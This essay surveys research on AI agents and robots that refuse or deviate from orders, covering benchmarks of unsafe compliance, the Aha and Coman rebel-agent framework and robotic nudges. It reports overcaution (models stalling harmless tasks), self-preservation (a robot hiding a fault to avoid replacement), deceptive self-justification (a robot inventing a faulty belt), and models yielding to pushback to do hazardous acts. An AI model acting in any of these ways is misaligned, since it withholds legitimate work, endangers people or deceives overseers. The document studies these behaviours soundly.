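In a 2022 paper, Briggs and colleagues rewrite a scene from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a dangerous area. In their version, Speedy warns that caustic vapours will probably damage it. An engineer replies that without the selenium they may die, and Speedy goes. This is clearly the right outcome, but the paper's own procedure would not produce it. The engineer has not denied that the vapours are harmful, so the goal still counts as unsafe and Speedy is still permitted to refuse.

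More recent systems add the option of asking a question. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark, covers policies that comply, refuse or ask for clarification. CATWAY goes further and derives the choice from the costs of getting it wrong. It estimates the probabilities that an order is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Carrying out an unsafe order costs 20, asking about it costs 2 and refusing it costs nothing. Carrying out a clear order costs nothing, asking about it costs 1 and refusing it costs 4. If an order is clear with probability *p* and otherwise unsafe, the expected costs are:

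- carry out: 20(1 − *p*)
- ask: *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*
- refuse: 4*p*

To minimize expected loss, the robot should carry out the order when *p* is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuse when *p* is below 2/5, and ask when *p* is in between, so a remote possibility of harm no longer blocks an order. In Derner's tests, which used written instructions and no moving robot, CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions.

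Even asking about an unsafe order is risky, because a person who insists may lead the robot to carry it out. Earlier experiments by Williams and Jackson, cited by Briggs and colleagues, suggest that asking for clarification of an inappropriate order, when the robot should reject it outright, can also have a bad influence on the speaker and on bystanders.

CATWAY solves only part of the problem, however. It assigns penalties for misclassifying an order but does not account for the good the order would do. Someone still has to decide whether the adrenaline order counts as clear or unsafe. Every order in the unsafe class carries the same penalty of 20, whether it would scald a child or is a harmless request from an unauthorised visitor.

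### A human who lies

The robot that was told "I will catch you" came to no harm because the person meant it. In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz call their robot "credulous" and admit that a malicious person could have badly damaged it by tricking it into walking off the table. The formulas do not distinguish true exceptions from false ones or take account of who supplied them.

This leaves a way round the authority rules. Dempster will turn off its obstacle detection only for an administrator, but if someone tells the robot that a brick wall is "not solid", it will ignore that wall. A person who wants to damage the robot therefore doesn't need to turn the detection off. A sensible repair would be to require the same authority to vouch for a fact that removes a safety objection as to turn the safety system off. That would stop a stranger but not a dishonest administrator. Briggs and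 Scheutz worry about a disgruntled employee who tricks an industrial robot into wrecking a warehouse and makes it look like a malfunction.

The robot should check a claim when it can. It can test a wall by pushing on it, but it can't test a promise in advance, so it has to rely on what it knows about the person. Ackerman jokes that the Nao had better be programmed never to trust that human again after a failed catch. That would be a reasonable rule, though it wouldn't prevent the first fall.

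People can also deceive a robot without saying anything false. Scheutz imagines a child who pretends to play catch and then ducks, so that the robot's ball flies out of an open window. To detect the trick, the robot would have to consider what the child intends as well as what usually happens when it throws a ball. But inferring intentions can also mislead the robot. Briggs and colleagues suggest that if the contractor had explicitly asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have taken this to imply consent, but a dishonest contractor could make the same request.

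### When reassurance is enough

Many newer robots run on general-purpose AI models, which can follow unsafe orders even when nobody lies to them. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one, an operator asks the robot to refrigerate anything that needs to stay cold, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. The only safe response is to decline and tell someone.

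When Alt described the scene in a chat and asked what a robot should do, the models chose the hazardous action in 14% of episodes. When they controlled a simulated robot arm, they carried it out in 47%. Across all settings, the models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes, so failure to notice it does not explain most of them. One model worked out that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but it decided to mention this in its final report and poured the bleach anyway.

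If a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, first by reassuring it, then by claiming to be in charge, and finally by pointing out the downside of declining and repeating the request. None of these replies mentioned the hazard. Even so, of the cases in which a model gave way, 74% came after the reassurance and another 20% after the claim of authority. For the *Salmonella* culture, the reassurance was little more than "the fridge is fine". By contrast, the 2015 Nao kept refusing when the person repeated the order, and changed its answer only when the person said something about the fall.

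Alt concludes that robots need rules about who may override a refusal and what an override must contain, such as an explicit acknowledgement of the specific hazard. "I will catch you" nearly meets that standard. A liar could also meet it, but someone who has had to name the hazard can't later claim they didn't know about it.

Resisting pushback is not enough if a model also leaves harmless tasks unfinished. The two GPT models in the test never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback, but they failed to finish between 19% and 28% of the harmless control tasks, often because they stopped to ask where to dispose of a harmless liquid. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, acted on the original hazardous instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes while controlling a robot, but gave way to pushback in 54 more.

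Training can make refusals more reliable. *HazardArena* (2026) reports tests on a real robot arm controlled by π₀, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. After training on safe tasks alone, the arm completed matched hazardous tasks, such as mixing cleaning products, in 39.6% of trials. After training that included refusals, that figure fell to 0.4%, while the arm's success rate on safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4% compared with 46.0%. The 39.6% probably understates the danger, since some hazardous attempts failed only because the arm lost its grip.

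A robot trained this way has no rule to cite. Briggs and colleagues argue that systems which learn how to act from human behaviour or preferences, without explicit principles, cannot justify their decisions by citing such principles. That also makes it harder for an honest person to correct a mistaken refusal. The Nao's objection rested on a premise, so the person across the desk could work out how to respond.

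## Triggers: the agent's own motivations

An agent can object to an order that is safe, legitimate and within its abilities because the order conflicts with its own motivation. A motivation here is a lasting preference, such as a game character's loyalty to its village. It usually stays the same even though the agent's goals change with each order.

### Motivation discrepancies

In goal-driven autonomy, an agent compares the state it expected with the state it observes. In 2014, Coman and Muñoz-Avila added the concept of a motivation discrepancy, which Amos-Binks and colleagues restate as a mismatch between the agent's motivation and its current plan, the state it observes or its current goal.

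Suppose a game character, a forest ranger who takes orders from the player, has a single motivation, to keep the forest's wolves safe.

- *Goal.* The player orders the ranger to kill a wolf that has been taking sheep. The goal is a state in which the wolf is dead, so every plan that achieves it conflicts with the motivation.
- *Plan.* The player orders the ranger to get a letter to the castle by nightfall. The goal is harmless, but the planner's quickest route begins with burning down a thicket where four wolves have their den.
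- *Observed state.* The ranger takes the letter by road instead, which harms no wolves, and on the way sees a wolf in a trap.

An ordinary goal-driven agent would walk past the trap. Its expectations concern the road and the letter, and nothing has gone wrong with either.

A programmer could implement all three checks with a score *m*(*s*) for how well a state *s* fits the motivation, and a tolerance θ. If *g* is the goal state, *s*₀ the state the agent observes now, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the states that the plan would pass through, the agent has a discrepancy with:

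- its goal if *m*(*g*) < θ
- its plan if *m*(*s*ᵢ) < θ for some *i* from 1 to *n*
- the observed state if *m*(*s*₀) < θ

Let *m* subtract one point for every wolf that is dead, trapped or homeless. With θ at 0, the ranger detects a discrepancy in all three episodes. With θ at −1, it tolerates one wolf in trouble, so it would obey the order to kill but would still object to the fire. The plan check also catches every bad goal, since a successful plan ends in the goal state. Checking the goal first still makes sense, because otherwise the agent could waste a long time looking for an acceptable way to do something it objects to.

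The ranger can resolve each of the three mismatches differently. If only the plan is the problem, the ranger can keep the goal and ask the planner for another route, and the player may never notice. If the goal itself is the problem, a new plan won't help, so the ranger has to drop the goal or act against its motivation. The trapped wolf gives the ranger a reason to add a goal, which leads to rebellion if the ranger puts the wolf before the letter against the player's wishes.

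Amos-Binks and colleagues add that an agent's motivations change, so a goal that once fitted them may stop fitting even if the order stays the same. A ranger that came to hate wolves after an attack would stop objecting to the hunt.

They also ask when an agent should run such checks. Observing takes little effort but reconsidering an intention takes a lot, so an agent can't reconsider every time it sees something. In their own models of betrayal and revenge, a character reconsiders when someone else's action has made its goal unachievable. A motivation discrepancy can also prompt reconsideration. The ranger needs this second trigger because the letter can still reach the castle, so the first would never make the ranger stop for the wolf.

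### Motivating and supporting factors

A discrepancy does not have to end in rebellion. Aha and Coman distinguish motivating factors, which provide the main drive, from supporting factors, which help determine whether and how the agent acts on it. Their example of a supporting factor is efficacy, the expectation that a rebellion can have the desired effect. They take it from social psychology, where it often has the same role in explanations of human protest.

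When Cara the engineer refuses to continue her project, her motivating factor is the danger to users. The expected efficacy of her refusal depends on whether her supervisor needs her. If a colleague could finish the work instead, refusing might achieve little, and she might do better to raise the matter with someone more senior.

Efficacy matters less to an agent that only wants to avoid taking part in something. If the ranger wants no part in killing a wolf, it succeeds by refusing, even if the player then shoots the wolf. But if it wants the wolf to live, refusing achieves little unless the player needs its help.

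A robot that learns which of its objections succeed will object most to people who give way easily. It will stop objecting to people who never listen, who may be most in need of a warning. Where there is a hazard, it seems safer to let expected efficacy influence how the robot objects but not whether it does.

Aha and Coman put emotion in either category, depending on the context. In a program, an emotion can be as simple as a stored number that events raise or lower, without the robot feeling anything. Suppose a search robot once fell down some stairs, and its "fear" value now rises whenever an order would take it near stairs. If it refuses to go down because the value has passed a threshold, fear is the motivating factor. Aha and Coman also suggest that a rebellion could be triggered by what they call anticipatory emotions, such as hope and fear about possible future states.

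Suppose the robot's map shows that the stairs have collapsed. The robot has a reason to object whatever its fear value, but it keeps the objection short because it detects that the operator is panicking. It objects because of what the map shows, and the operator's emotion affects only how it objects. Aha and Coman also suggest that an agent could use a model of the interactor's emotional state to judge whether this is a good moment to rebel at all.

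One way to tell whether a factor is a motive is to ask whether it could by itself give the agent a reason to rebel. Fear could, but expected efficacy could not, because even an agent certain of success has no reason to refuse an order it doesn't object to. Asking whether the agent would still rebel without the factor is a less reliable test, since an agent with a strong motive may also not rebel if it has no hope of success.

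Emotion is a troublesome motive for rebellion because an emotion score does not record what raised it. Under Aha and Coman's "discontent" trigger, five minor annoyances on Monday could raise the score to the threshold, and the robot would then refuse the first mildly annoying request on Tuesday. Its user could do little about this, because Monday's events caused most of it. Aha and Coman also mention emotional contagion, by which one agent's emotion could spread rebellion to others, so a robot could refuse an order because of another robot's grievance. They concede that the implications may be problematic.

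### Motives beyond ethics and safety

Unlike people, AI agents do not all share the same general cognitive architecture, so Aha and Coman conclude that no list of motivating factors will fit every agent. They offer theirs as examples that depend on how an agent works, what it is for and whom it deals with. Ethics and safety come first on the list. The other four are less familiar as reasons for a machine to refuse something, and each requires the program to represent quite a lot.

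**Team solidarity and trust.** Aha and Coman argue that a robot in a long-term team must sometimes say "no" on the team's behalf, and sometimes to its own teammates. Suppose a warehouse robot works with two packers, Ana and Ben, and the manager asks it to accept an extra lorry for the team. The robot needs a model of who is on the team, each member's current workload and how much each has managed in the past. If its records show that Ben makes mistakes above 40 boxes an hour, and the lorry would raise his load from 35 to 45, it has grounds to object. It should probably ask Ben first, since he might want the overtime.

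To account for trust, the robot also needs a record of how much each person relies on it and how past refusals changed that. Aha and Coman expect rebellion to strain trust but think it can also increase it, depending on the cause and on how both sides behave afterwards. Cara's colleagues may trust her expertise more after she insists on fixing the flaw. Trust and distrust can also be motivating or supporting factors. A robot might refuse an order because it distrusts the person giving it, or it might refuse for another reason and decide how bluntly to say so based on how much it trusts that person.

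**Believability.** In the film project, Cara the actor rebels against the director, but the character she plays isn't rebelling against anyone. A game can contain both a "lawful good" character that refuses the player's order to steal and an AI actor that refuses the drama manager's instruction to make that character steal. The character needs only a representation of its own values, while the actor needs a model of the character's personality, a record of what the player has seen the character do, and an estimate of what the player would find out of character.

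Aha and Coman believe such assertiveness also encourages people to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, treating the agent as rational and as having beliefs, desires and goals. They cite experiments in which people who took this stance towards an AI collaborator performed better on shared cognitive tasks. But this benefit depends on how the agent appears to people, so a designer could get it with staged objections. That is fine for a game character, but a robot colleague that staged objections would teach people to ignore its real ones.

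**Self-actualisation.** An agent may object that a task would waste its strengths or teach it nothing. To do so, it must estimate its skill at each task, predict how much practice would improve that skill, and know what else it could do. A robot that sorts parcels correctly 99% of the time but opens only 60% of doors has little to learn from another day of sorting. The more doors it has to open, the more reason its owner has to let it practise on them instead. An objection about wasted strengths is easier to accept, because it usually amounts to a suggestion that another robot could do the job better.

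**Social justice.** An agent that protests on behalf of a human group has to represent who belongs to the group, what rights its members have and what would count as evidence that someone is denying those rights. Mirsky and Stone mention a scenario from Coman and Aha's 2018 article that involves an observer of a hiring committee. A program in that position could compare how often the committee shortlists equally qualified applicants from different groups. The comparison is simple once someone has defined "equally qualified", but the dispute is often about that definition.

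Aha and Coman write that the agent might "identify" or "sympathize" with the group, and they put both words in quotation marks. Somebody has to choose a group for a program, whereas a person belongs to one through birth, history or conviction. The group's members may not have asked for the agent's support and may disagree about what they want.

### Whether rebellion survives shared information

Aha and Coman hold that rebellion usually comes from a difference in information. If so, many rebellions should end once the two sides share what they know.

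Some disagreements between an agent and a person would clearly end once the person knew what the agent knows. *Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) describes a robot helping a person cut down trees. The person is too busy to notice a potentially dangerous animal, so the robot stops work to warn them, and after that the two have nothing to disagree about. The paper also counts an agent as rebelling when it refuses to set out for a destination because it has too little fuel. This is closer to inability than to rebellion, but a look at the fuel gauge would resolve the disagreement just as quickly.

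The programmed agent, a gardening robot on a simulated grid, is a harder case. Its goals are to remove every invasive plant and preserve every native one, but its herbicide also kills plants on neighbouring squares. The robot has "goal expectations", meaning that it expects a goal that it has achieved, or that was true from the start, to stay achieved unless some agent undoes it. After accidentally killing a native plant, it checks whether pursuing each remaining goal would undo another. In the paper's example, it refuses to spray an invasive plant because the spray would also kill two native ones. It then informs the human and drops the goal.

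If the human did not know how far the spray reaches, the explanation ends the dispute. But a human who knew might still want the invasive plant gone because it would otherwise crowd out a dozen native plants next year. In that case the robot lacks information, but it could not use that information if told, because its rule is to reject any goal that would undo another and it has no way to represent what the invasive plant might do later.

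Two agents that want the same outcomes, believe the same facts and reason equally well will favour the same action. If an agent still rebels after both sides have shared all their information, the two must differ in their reasoning or their aims. People and machines often reason differently. A robot may have compared ten thousand schedules to find that the extra lorry will make the team late, which the manager can miss when looking at the same data.

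The main difficulty for Aha and Coman's claim is that agents can have different aims. When Cara tells her company that she would learn nothing in the new position, the company may believe her and still want her to take it. The protest campaign she later leads does not depend on the dominant group's ignorance either. Aha and Coman can reply that they count an agent's own motivation as subjective information, so the company did lack information until she told it. But the disagreement would end only if the company came to want her to learn, and knowing that she wants to does not ensure this.

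If subjective information counts, the claim covers almost every conflict of aims. Calling such a conflict a difference in information wrongly suggests that an explanation will resolve it. The claim is more useful when it concerns objective facts, such as the animal behind the logger or the reach of the spray. Aha and Coman give no count of cases to support "usually", but the claim is plausible for robots designed with no aims beyond their users'.

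Even a disagreement about plain facts can persist when the robot cannot share what it knows. It may not have time to explain, such as when a car is approaching fast. The warehouse robot has time, but to justify its refusal it would have to tell the manager that Ben makes mistakes under pressure, which could harm the colleague it is trying to protect.

### Egoistic and altruistic rebellion

A rebellion that comes from differing aims can be altruistic, if it serves others, or egoistic, if it serves the agent itself. For a machine without feelings, "egoistic" can only mean that the motive concerns the machine's own condition, such as its charge, skills or survival.

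Mirsky and Stone point out that an agent's egoistic motives can relate to the user's in three ways. They may partly overlap, as when a robot takes a detour to refuel, which lets it work longer, or to look at a newly opened shop that its handler might want to visit. They may be unrelated, as when a robot uses its sensors to gather research data. Or they may be adversarial. Mirsky and Stone take this division from planning research by Freedman and Fukunaga, who call the cases assistive, independent and adversarial.

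They accept only the assistive case as intelligent disobedience, but they also describe intelligent disobedience as altruistic. The refuelling detour would then be both egoistic and altruistic. The contradiction disappears if we ask separately whose interests the agent is pursuing and how the user fares. This table of examples separates the two questions, and its refuelling robot comes from Mirsky and Stone.

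| Motive | Assists the user | Independent of the user | Opposes the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | Takes a detour to refuel so that it can work longer | Practises a skill the user will never need | Hides a fault so that the user will not replace it |
| Altruistic | Refuses to lead a blind handler into traffic | Stops to help a stranger who has fallen | Refuses to fetch luggage for a thief |

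So an altruistic rebel may not be on the user's side. The robot that gathers research data is also hard to classify. Mirsky and Stone call its motives egoistic, but a robot has no use for research data, and the likely beneficiaries are the researchers or the manufacturer. A motive that looks to the user like the robot's own may therefore be that of the company that sold it.

Users have the least reason to accept self-interested motives. When a robot refuses in order to protect someone, the user can see the purpose of the refusal, even if it is inconvenient. A robot's motive to stay charged or learn something new matters to the user only as far as it makes the robot more useful. If it does not, the refusal inconveniences the user without any benefit in return. This assumes that the robot has no welfare of its own. If it could suffer, its interests might count directly.

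Designers can use an agent's concern for itself to serve the user's longer-term interests. Mirsky and Stone consider a person who steers an unmanned aircraft into a wall. Asimov's laws rank obedience above self-preservation, so the aircraft would have to obey. Mirsky and Stone think it should not. The operator has probably made a mistake, and an aircraft that protects itself can be used again. In a game, even selfishness can serve the user, because a player who recruits a cowardly thief expects the thief to run away.

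This reply justifies the motive only as a stand-in for what the user wants, so the agent should stop acting on it when the user understands and accepts the consequences. If the operator answers that hitting the wall is the only way to keep the aircraft off a crowded street, the aircraft no longer has a reason to resist. The reply doesn't justify motives that are independent of what the user wants. Mirsky and Stone suggest that the ability to gather research data might be desirable in robots working in the real world, but a user who gains nothing from it would have to agree to it beforehand.

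Self-interest also gives an agent a reason to misrepresent its motives. Coman and Aha allow for rebels that justify themselves deceptively. People accept a safety reason more readily than a selfish one, so a robot that objects to sorting parcels because it learns nothing from the work would do better to claim that the conveyor belt is faulty. Its supervisor can repair or replace the belt and see whether the robot goes back to sorting.

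## Targets: whose behaviour is at issue, and who starts the exchange

The "target" of a rebellion can mean either the party the agent rebels against or the behaviour the rebellion is about. A robot that objects to sorting parcels opposes its supervisor over its own behaviour. If it tells the supervisor to stop smoking next to the packaging, it opposes the same person over something the supervisor is doing.

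### The interactor and the behaviour in dispute

The interactor, the party that the agent rebels against, can be a whole group, as in Cara scenarios 3 and 7. The agent can also talk to someone other than the interactor. *The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) simulates drones that can prompt one another to rebel, and the drone that receives the message is an ally against the operator.

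Two parties can also swap roles. Amos-Binks and colleagues plan a story in which a prisoner called Smith embezzles money while the prison warden helps him towards a trial that could clear his name. The warden then refuses the trial and plans to retire rich. Smith either takes revenge by planting errors in the accounts so that the scheme fails, or seeks justice by reporting the warden to the tax authorities. The warden is the rebel in the betrayal and the interactor in Smith's response. Amos-Binks and colleagues call this a "chain of rebellion" and suggest extending Aha and Coman's framework to cover it. The warden is the player's character, so the chain starts with a human, and the definition of a rebel agent would exclude humans.

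Aha and Coman separately classify rebellion by its focus, meaning whose behaviour is in dispute. Rebellion is inward-oriented when it concerns the rebel's own behaviour and outward-oriented when the rebel objects to the interactor's behaviour. Giving an order is also behaviour, so in a sense every refusal objects to something the interactor did. The distinction therefore works only if the order itself doesn't count as the behaviour in dispute.

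The focus of a rebellion depends on whose behaviour it is meant to change, not on who made the mistake. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues gave their drones the ability to rebel partly because users in earlier experiments, who were busy with other tasks and had several aircraft to control, had failed to steer drones away from danger. Although the user made the mistake, a drone that flies around the danger changes only its own behaviour, so its rebellion is inward-oriented. If it told the user to pay attention to the map, its rebellion would be outward-oriented.

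Amos-Binks and colleagues classify betrayal, revenge and justice as inward-oriented, on the grounds that the rebel changes its own behaviour and does not prevent another agent from behaving in a certain way. This fits the warden, who stops cooperating. It fits revenge badly, because their definition of revenge requires a step that can make the other agent's plan fail. "Outward-oriented" doesn't quite fit revenge either, because Smith wants the warden's behaviour to fail, which is different from objecting to it. He does not ask the warden to stop, and he hides the errors so that the warden will carry on.

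### Who starts the exchange

Rebellion is reactive when the interactor starts the interaction that leads to it, for example by making a request that the agent rejects. It is proactive when the agent starts the interaction by objecting to behaviour, attitudes or a general situation, with no specific request to reject.

This definition tests both who starts the exchange and whether there is a request. The two tests usually give the same result, but they give different results in scenario 3. In this line experiment, the experimenter asks the participants for their answers, so Cara does not speak first, but nobody asks her to agree with the group. Aha and Coman classify her answer as proactive, which suggests that the second test matters more to them.

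It makes sense to say that the interactor starts the exchange only by addressing the agent, with a request or at least a question. Amos-Binks and colleagues call Smith's revenge reactive because the warden's betrayal came before it. But if bad behaviour were enough to start an exchange, every objection to someone's behaviour would be reactive, since the behaviour always comes first, and Aha and Coman give examples of proactive ones.

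### The four combinations

Aha and Coman adapt their names for the two inward-oriented combinations from social influence theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people influence each other's behaviour. Complying means doing what someone requests, and conforming means matching what others do without being asked.

*Non-compliance* is inward-oriented and reactive, as when the Nao would not walk off the desk. Boggs and colleagues put their own drone in the same category because it tries to drop a goal only after the operator has issued it.

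*Non-conformity* is inward-oriented and proactive, and means refusing to adjust one's behaviour to fit in. Aha and Coman's example is Cara in scenario 3, and they place none of the existing AI systems they discuss in this category. A machine can be non-conforming only if it is under some pressure to conform. Suppose five robots inspect a weld, and four report that it is sound while the fifth reports a crack. The fifth is non-conforming if its program normally revises its findings towards the majority, but it keeps its own finding because its sensor was closest to the weld. If it never sees the other reports, it has no pressure to resist.

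For outward-oriented rebellion, Aha and Coman cite two papers. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, in *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (2011), built a robot that decides whether to point out a teammate's deviation from the plan. Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges* (2016), discuss robots that try to make their owners behave more ethically. In both, the robot generally starts the exchange.

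| | Reactive: the interactor starts | Proactive: the agent starts |
|---|---|---|
| Inward-oriented: the agent's own behaviour | Non-compliance. A Nao refuses to walk off a desk. A drone asks to drop a goal that would kill endangered plants. | Non-conformity. Cara gives her own answer in the line experiment. |
| Outward-oriented: the interactor's behaviour | No name and no example in the 2017 framework | No name. A patrol robot corrects a teammate. A companion robot nudges a parent to attend to a child. |

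The names are probably missing because the other two come from compliance and conformity, which both describe someone under the influence of others. In outward-oriented rebellion, the agent is trying to influence someone else, so the opposites of those terms don't fit.

### An invented case for the empty cell

Outward-oriented rebellion can be reactive. For example, a technician might say to a robot assistant, "I'm going to skip the pressure test on this pump, all right?" and the robot might reply, "No, the last two pumps from this batch leaked." The technician started the exchange, and the behaviour in dispute is the technician's.

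Small changes move the example into a different cell. If the technician asks the robot to sign a form saying that the pump passed, and the robot refuses, this is non-compliance, because the dispute is about what the robot will do. If the technician only asks the time, and the robot answers and then brings up the test, this is closer to proactive rebellion, because the technician spoke first but the robot didn't reject a request.

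The category is therefore stable only when the interactor asks for the agent's agreement but can go ahead without it. The robot's answer can count as rebellion even though the technician asked for its opinion, because people who ask "all right?" often want a yes, and an assistant designed to please would have given one. People often ask chatbots to approve an email they are about to send or a decision they have already made, so cases in this category may be more common in practice than in the literature.

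### A teammate who goes the wrong way

In *ACT-R/E*, Trafton and colleagues describe how the robot built by Hiatt and colleagues works. In one scenario, a robot and a person are patrolling together, with orders to go to the south area next. New orders then send them to the west area instead. When they finish in their current area, the person heads south.

The robot runs on ACT-R/E, a program that simulates how people perceive, think and act, including how they forget. It uses the program to work out why the person did something unexpected:

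1. It considers different beliefs that the person might hold, such as that the next area is west, or that it is still south.
2. For each belief, it simulates the person's decision. The simulation combines that belief and the person's stated goal with the robot's own decision-making rules, and predicts what the person will do next.
3. It looks for the simulation that best explains what the person actually did.

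A person who believed the next area was west would go west, but one who remembered only the old order would go south. When the person goes south, the robot infers that she has forgotten the change and reminds her of it.

Psychologists call the ability to understand other people's beliefs, desires and intentions a theory of mind. The robot needs one because an unexpected action is not always a mistake. Hiatt and colleagues wanted the robot to allow for people who have different beliefs and for people who act differently on the same beliefs. Suppose the person had set off for the west area by an unusual route. That would be consistent with her knowing the new orders, so the robot would have no reason to correct her.

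The researchers compared this robot with one that pointed out every discrepancy and one that followed the person without comment. Thirty-five participants watched videos of the robots in the patrol scenario and an office scenario, each with two situations in which the person did something unexpected. They then rated each robot out of 7:

| Robot | Intelligence | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses theory of mind | 6.24 | 5.67 |
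| Points out every discrepancy | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Follows without comment | 2.81 | 3.28 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The robot that pointed out everything scored 2.19 points higher on intelligence than the silent one. That is nearly two thirds of the gap between the worst robot and the best, so most of the improvement came from speaking up at all.

The participants judged from videos how the robots came across, so the experiment doesn't show whether the corrections would make a patrol more successful or how often the robot would misjudge a real teammate. Trafton and colleagues report better evidence of accuracy from a simpler task, in which people told a story to a robot and had to resume after an interruption. The robot predicted who had lost their place and reminded them of the last thing they had said. Among the 11 people who told their story to this robot, it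 helped everyone who seemed to need help and gave few unnecessary reminders.

The patrol robot is an unusual rebel because it is the one following orders. It opposes its teammate, who has gone south, and supports whoever sent them both west. If she has only forgotten the order, the robot's correction should end the disagreement at once. The conflict would be more serious if she had gone south on purpose, for instance because she had heard someone calling for help there. To handle that case, the robot would have to include it among its simulations or ask her.

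### Nudging people to behave better

Borenstein and Arkin are concerned with people's ethics, where a reminder of the facts may not be enough. They take the term "nudge" from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who use it for attempts to shape behaviour without laws or regulations. One of Thaler and Sunstein's examples is the cash machine that returns the card before dispensing the money, so that customers are less likely to leave the card behind.

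In one of Borenstein and Arkin's examples, a parent is working while a child sits alone in front of the television for a long time, and a robot taps the parent to draw attention to the child. In another, a companion robot smiles when children share their toys and looks disappointed when one refuses. A robot could also check its owner's diary for free time and suggest volunteering for an adult literacy campaign. The paper discusses whether designers should build such robots, but does not test any in an experiment.

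These nudges are harder to justify than the cash machine's because they mainly benefit someone other than the person being nudged. The parent is the interactor, but the robot acts for the child. Even paternalism is controversial, and it at least interferes with people for their own good.

The main objection is that the robot manipulates people. Deliberately manipulating someone who can reason may fail to respect that person, however good the motive. A more practical worry is that similar techniques can be misused to push people to vote for a particular candidate, overspend or turn against part of the population.

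Borenstein and Arkin reply that nudging is arguably justifiable in at least some cases, because people forget things, get distracted, act irrationally and sometimes put themselves in great danger. Many companies already offer their employees incentives to exercise, and most people accept nudges for children. Borenstein and Arkin concede that it is harder to defend interfering with the choices of a rational adult. They also point out that people can switch a robot off, which makes its influence easier to reverse than the effects of some biomedical attempts to improve people's morals.

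The reply works well for a parent who has lost track of time and would welcome the tap, a case that resembles the patrol robot's reminder. It doesn't work for a parent who knows that the child is alone but has to finish the work tonight. In her case, the robot is acting on a different view of what matters more.

The objection also depends on how the robot nudges. If the robot says "please stop doing that", the parent knows that it objects and can tell it why it is wrong. But if it tilts its head and crosses its arms, it may influence her without her noticing, so she cannot respond. Borenstein and Arkin suggest that subtle cues may influence people more than a lecture would. If so, the most effective nudges will often be the hardest to defend. Calboli (2022) examines this transparency problem in robots and notes that scholars want nudges to be transparent to protect people's autonomy. However,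 the philosophical paper *Who Is Afraid of Robotic Nudges?* argues that liberalism has no single answer on whether robots may nudge, because the answer depends on how one understands and values autonomy.

Borenstein and Arkin consider three levels of control a user could have over a robot's nudges. With "opt in", the robot nudges only if the user has chosen this. With "opt out", it nudges until the user changes the setting. With "no way out", the user can avoid the nudges only by not buying or using the robot. They give arguments for and against each and do not decide whether any robot should nudge people to be more ethical.

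Opting in is the best answer to the charge of manipulation, at least if users understand what they are agreeing to. It also makes the robot less of a rebel, because a robot that reminds its owner to give to charity is then following the owner's earlier instruction. But the people who sign up for such reminders are probably not the ones who most need them. "No way out" would reach more of the people who don't sign up, but it would remove the consent that made the nudges acceptable.

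### One act with two targets

Some acts concern both parties' behaviour at once. For example, a robot helping a person carry a heavy load stops because of an obstacle behind the person. In Boggs and colleagues' version, the person is walking backwards, and the robot also warns them.

The robot's stop is inward-oriented because the robot is refusing to continue its own part of the task. Its warning is outward-oriented because it concerns where the person is walking. Even without the warning, the stop would also be outward-oriented, because the two are holding the same load and the person cannot easily keep walking once the robot stands still. If the robot were carrying a box by itself and stopped in front of an obstacle, only its own behaviour would be at issue. Only the person's behaviour would be at issue if the robot walked beside them empty-handed and called out a warning.

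The example is also hard to classify by who starts the exchange. The person has not just asked for anything, so the robot seems to be proactive. The inward-oriented part would then be non-conformity by Aha and Coman's definition, although the robot is hardly refusing to fit in. The original order to carry the load could instead count as the start, making the stop non-compliance, but then almost any objection a robot raised during a job would be reactive. It seems better to classify the robot as proactive and accept that "non-conformity" is too narrow a name for all proactive, inward-oriented behaviour.

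Mirsky gives the example of a guide robot that must not let a blind person cross in front of a car. If the handler has just said "forward", the robot reacts to that order by refusing to move and holding the handler back through the harness. This is the nearest thing to a published case of reactive, outward-oriented rebellion, though it is also non-compliance.

The physical connection matters when designers decide what a robot may do. A robot that refuses to fetch a ladder leaves its owner free to fetch it, so letting it refuse may seem fairly harmless. When a robot shares a load or a harness with someone, letting it stop itself also lets it stop that person, perhaps abruptly enough to make them stumble. If the obstacle is still several steps away, the carrying robot should warn the person and slow down before it stops.

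## Expression: open refusal, questioning and quiet deviation

A robot helping someone carry a heavy load could express the same objection by stopping abruptly, calling out a warning or slowly lowering its end to the floor. Aha and Coman classify rebellions as explicit or implicit, based on how they are expressed. Other researchers have adopted both terms, but not always with the same meaning.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

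In explicit rebellion, the agent shows its opposition openly, as Cara does in scenario 1, where her parents can see that she is angry. Aha and Coman define implicit rebellion as expressing an opinion that differs from everyone else's without directly refusing or criticising anything. In their example, the line experiment in scenario 3, Cara gives her own answer but never tells the others that they are wrong.

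Boggs and colleagues cite the same framework but describe implicit rebellion as a disagreement that stays inside the agent. They call a rebellion explicit if it is visible. By that standard, Cara's answer in the line experiment is explicit, because the whole group hears it.

The two senses of implicit rebellion have different practical consequences. In the weld inspection example, only the fifth robot detects a crack. If it reports the crack without commenting on the other reports, it rebels implicitly in Aha and Coman's sense, and a supervisor can send someone to look. If it reports a sound weld to match the others, it rebels implicitly in Boggs and colleagues' sense, and the crack stays in the weld unless somebody inspects the robot's memory.

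Aha and Coman's version fits the definition of a rebel agent better, because a robot that disagrees but conforms anyway has not objected to, rejected or challenged anything. If private disagreement counted as rebellion, a robot could rebel without ever disobeying an order. That meaning is still useful to developers, because a disagreement can leave a record before it has any outward effect. The program that controls Boggs and colleagues' drone marks a goal in memory as a target for rebellion before it sends the operator a message. A developer could look for such marks even in a drone that always obeyed.

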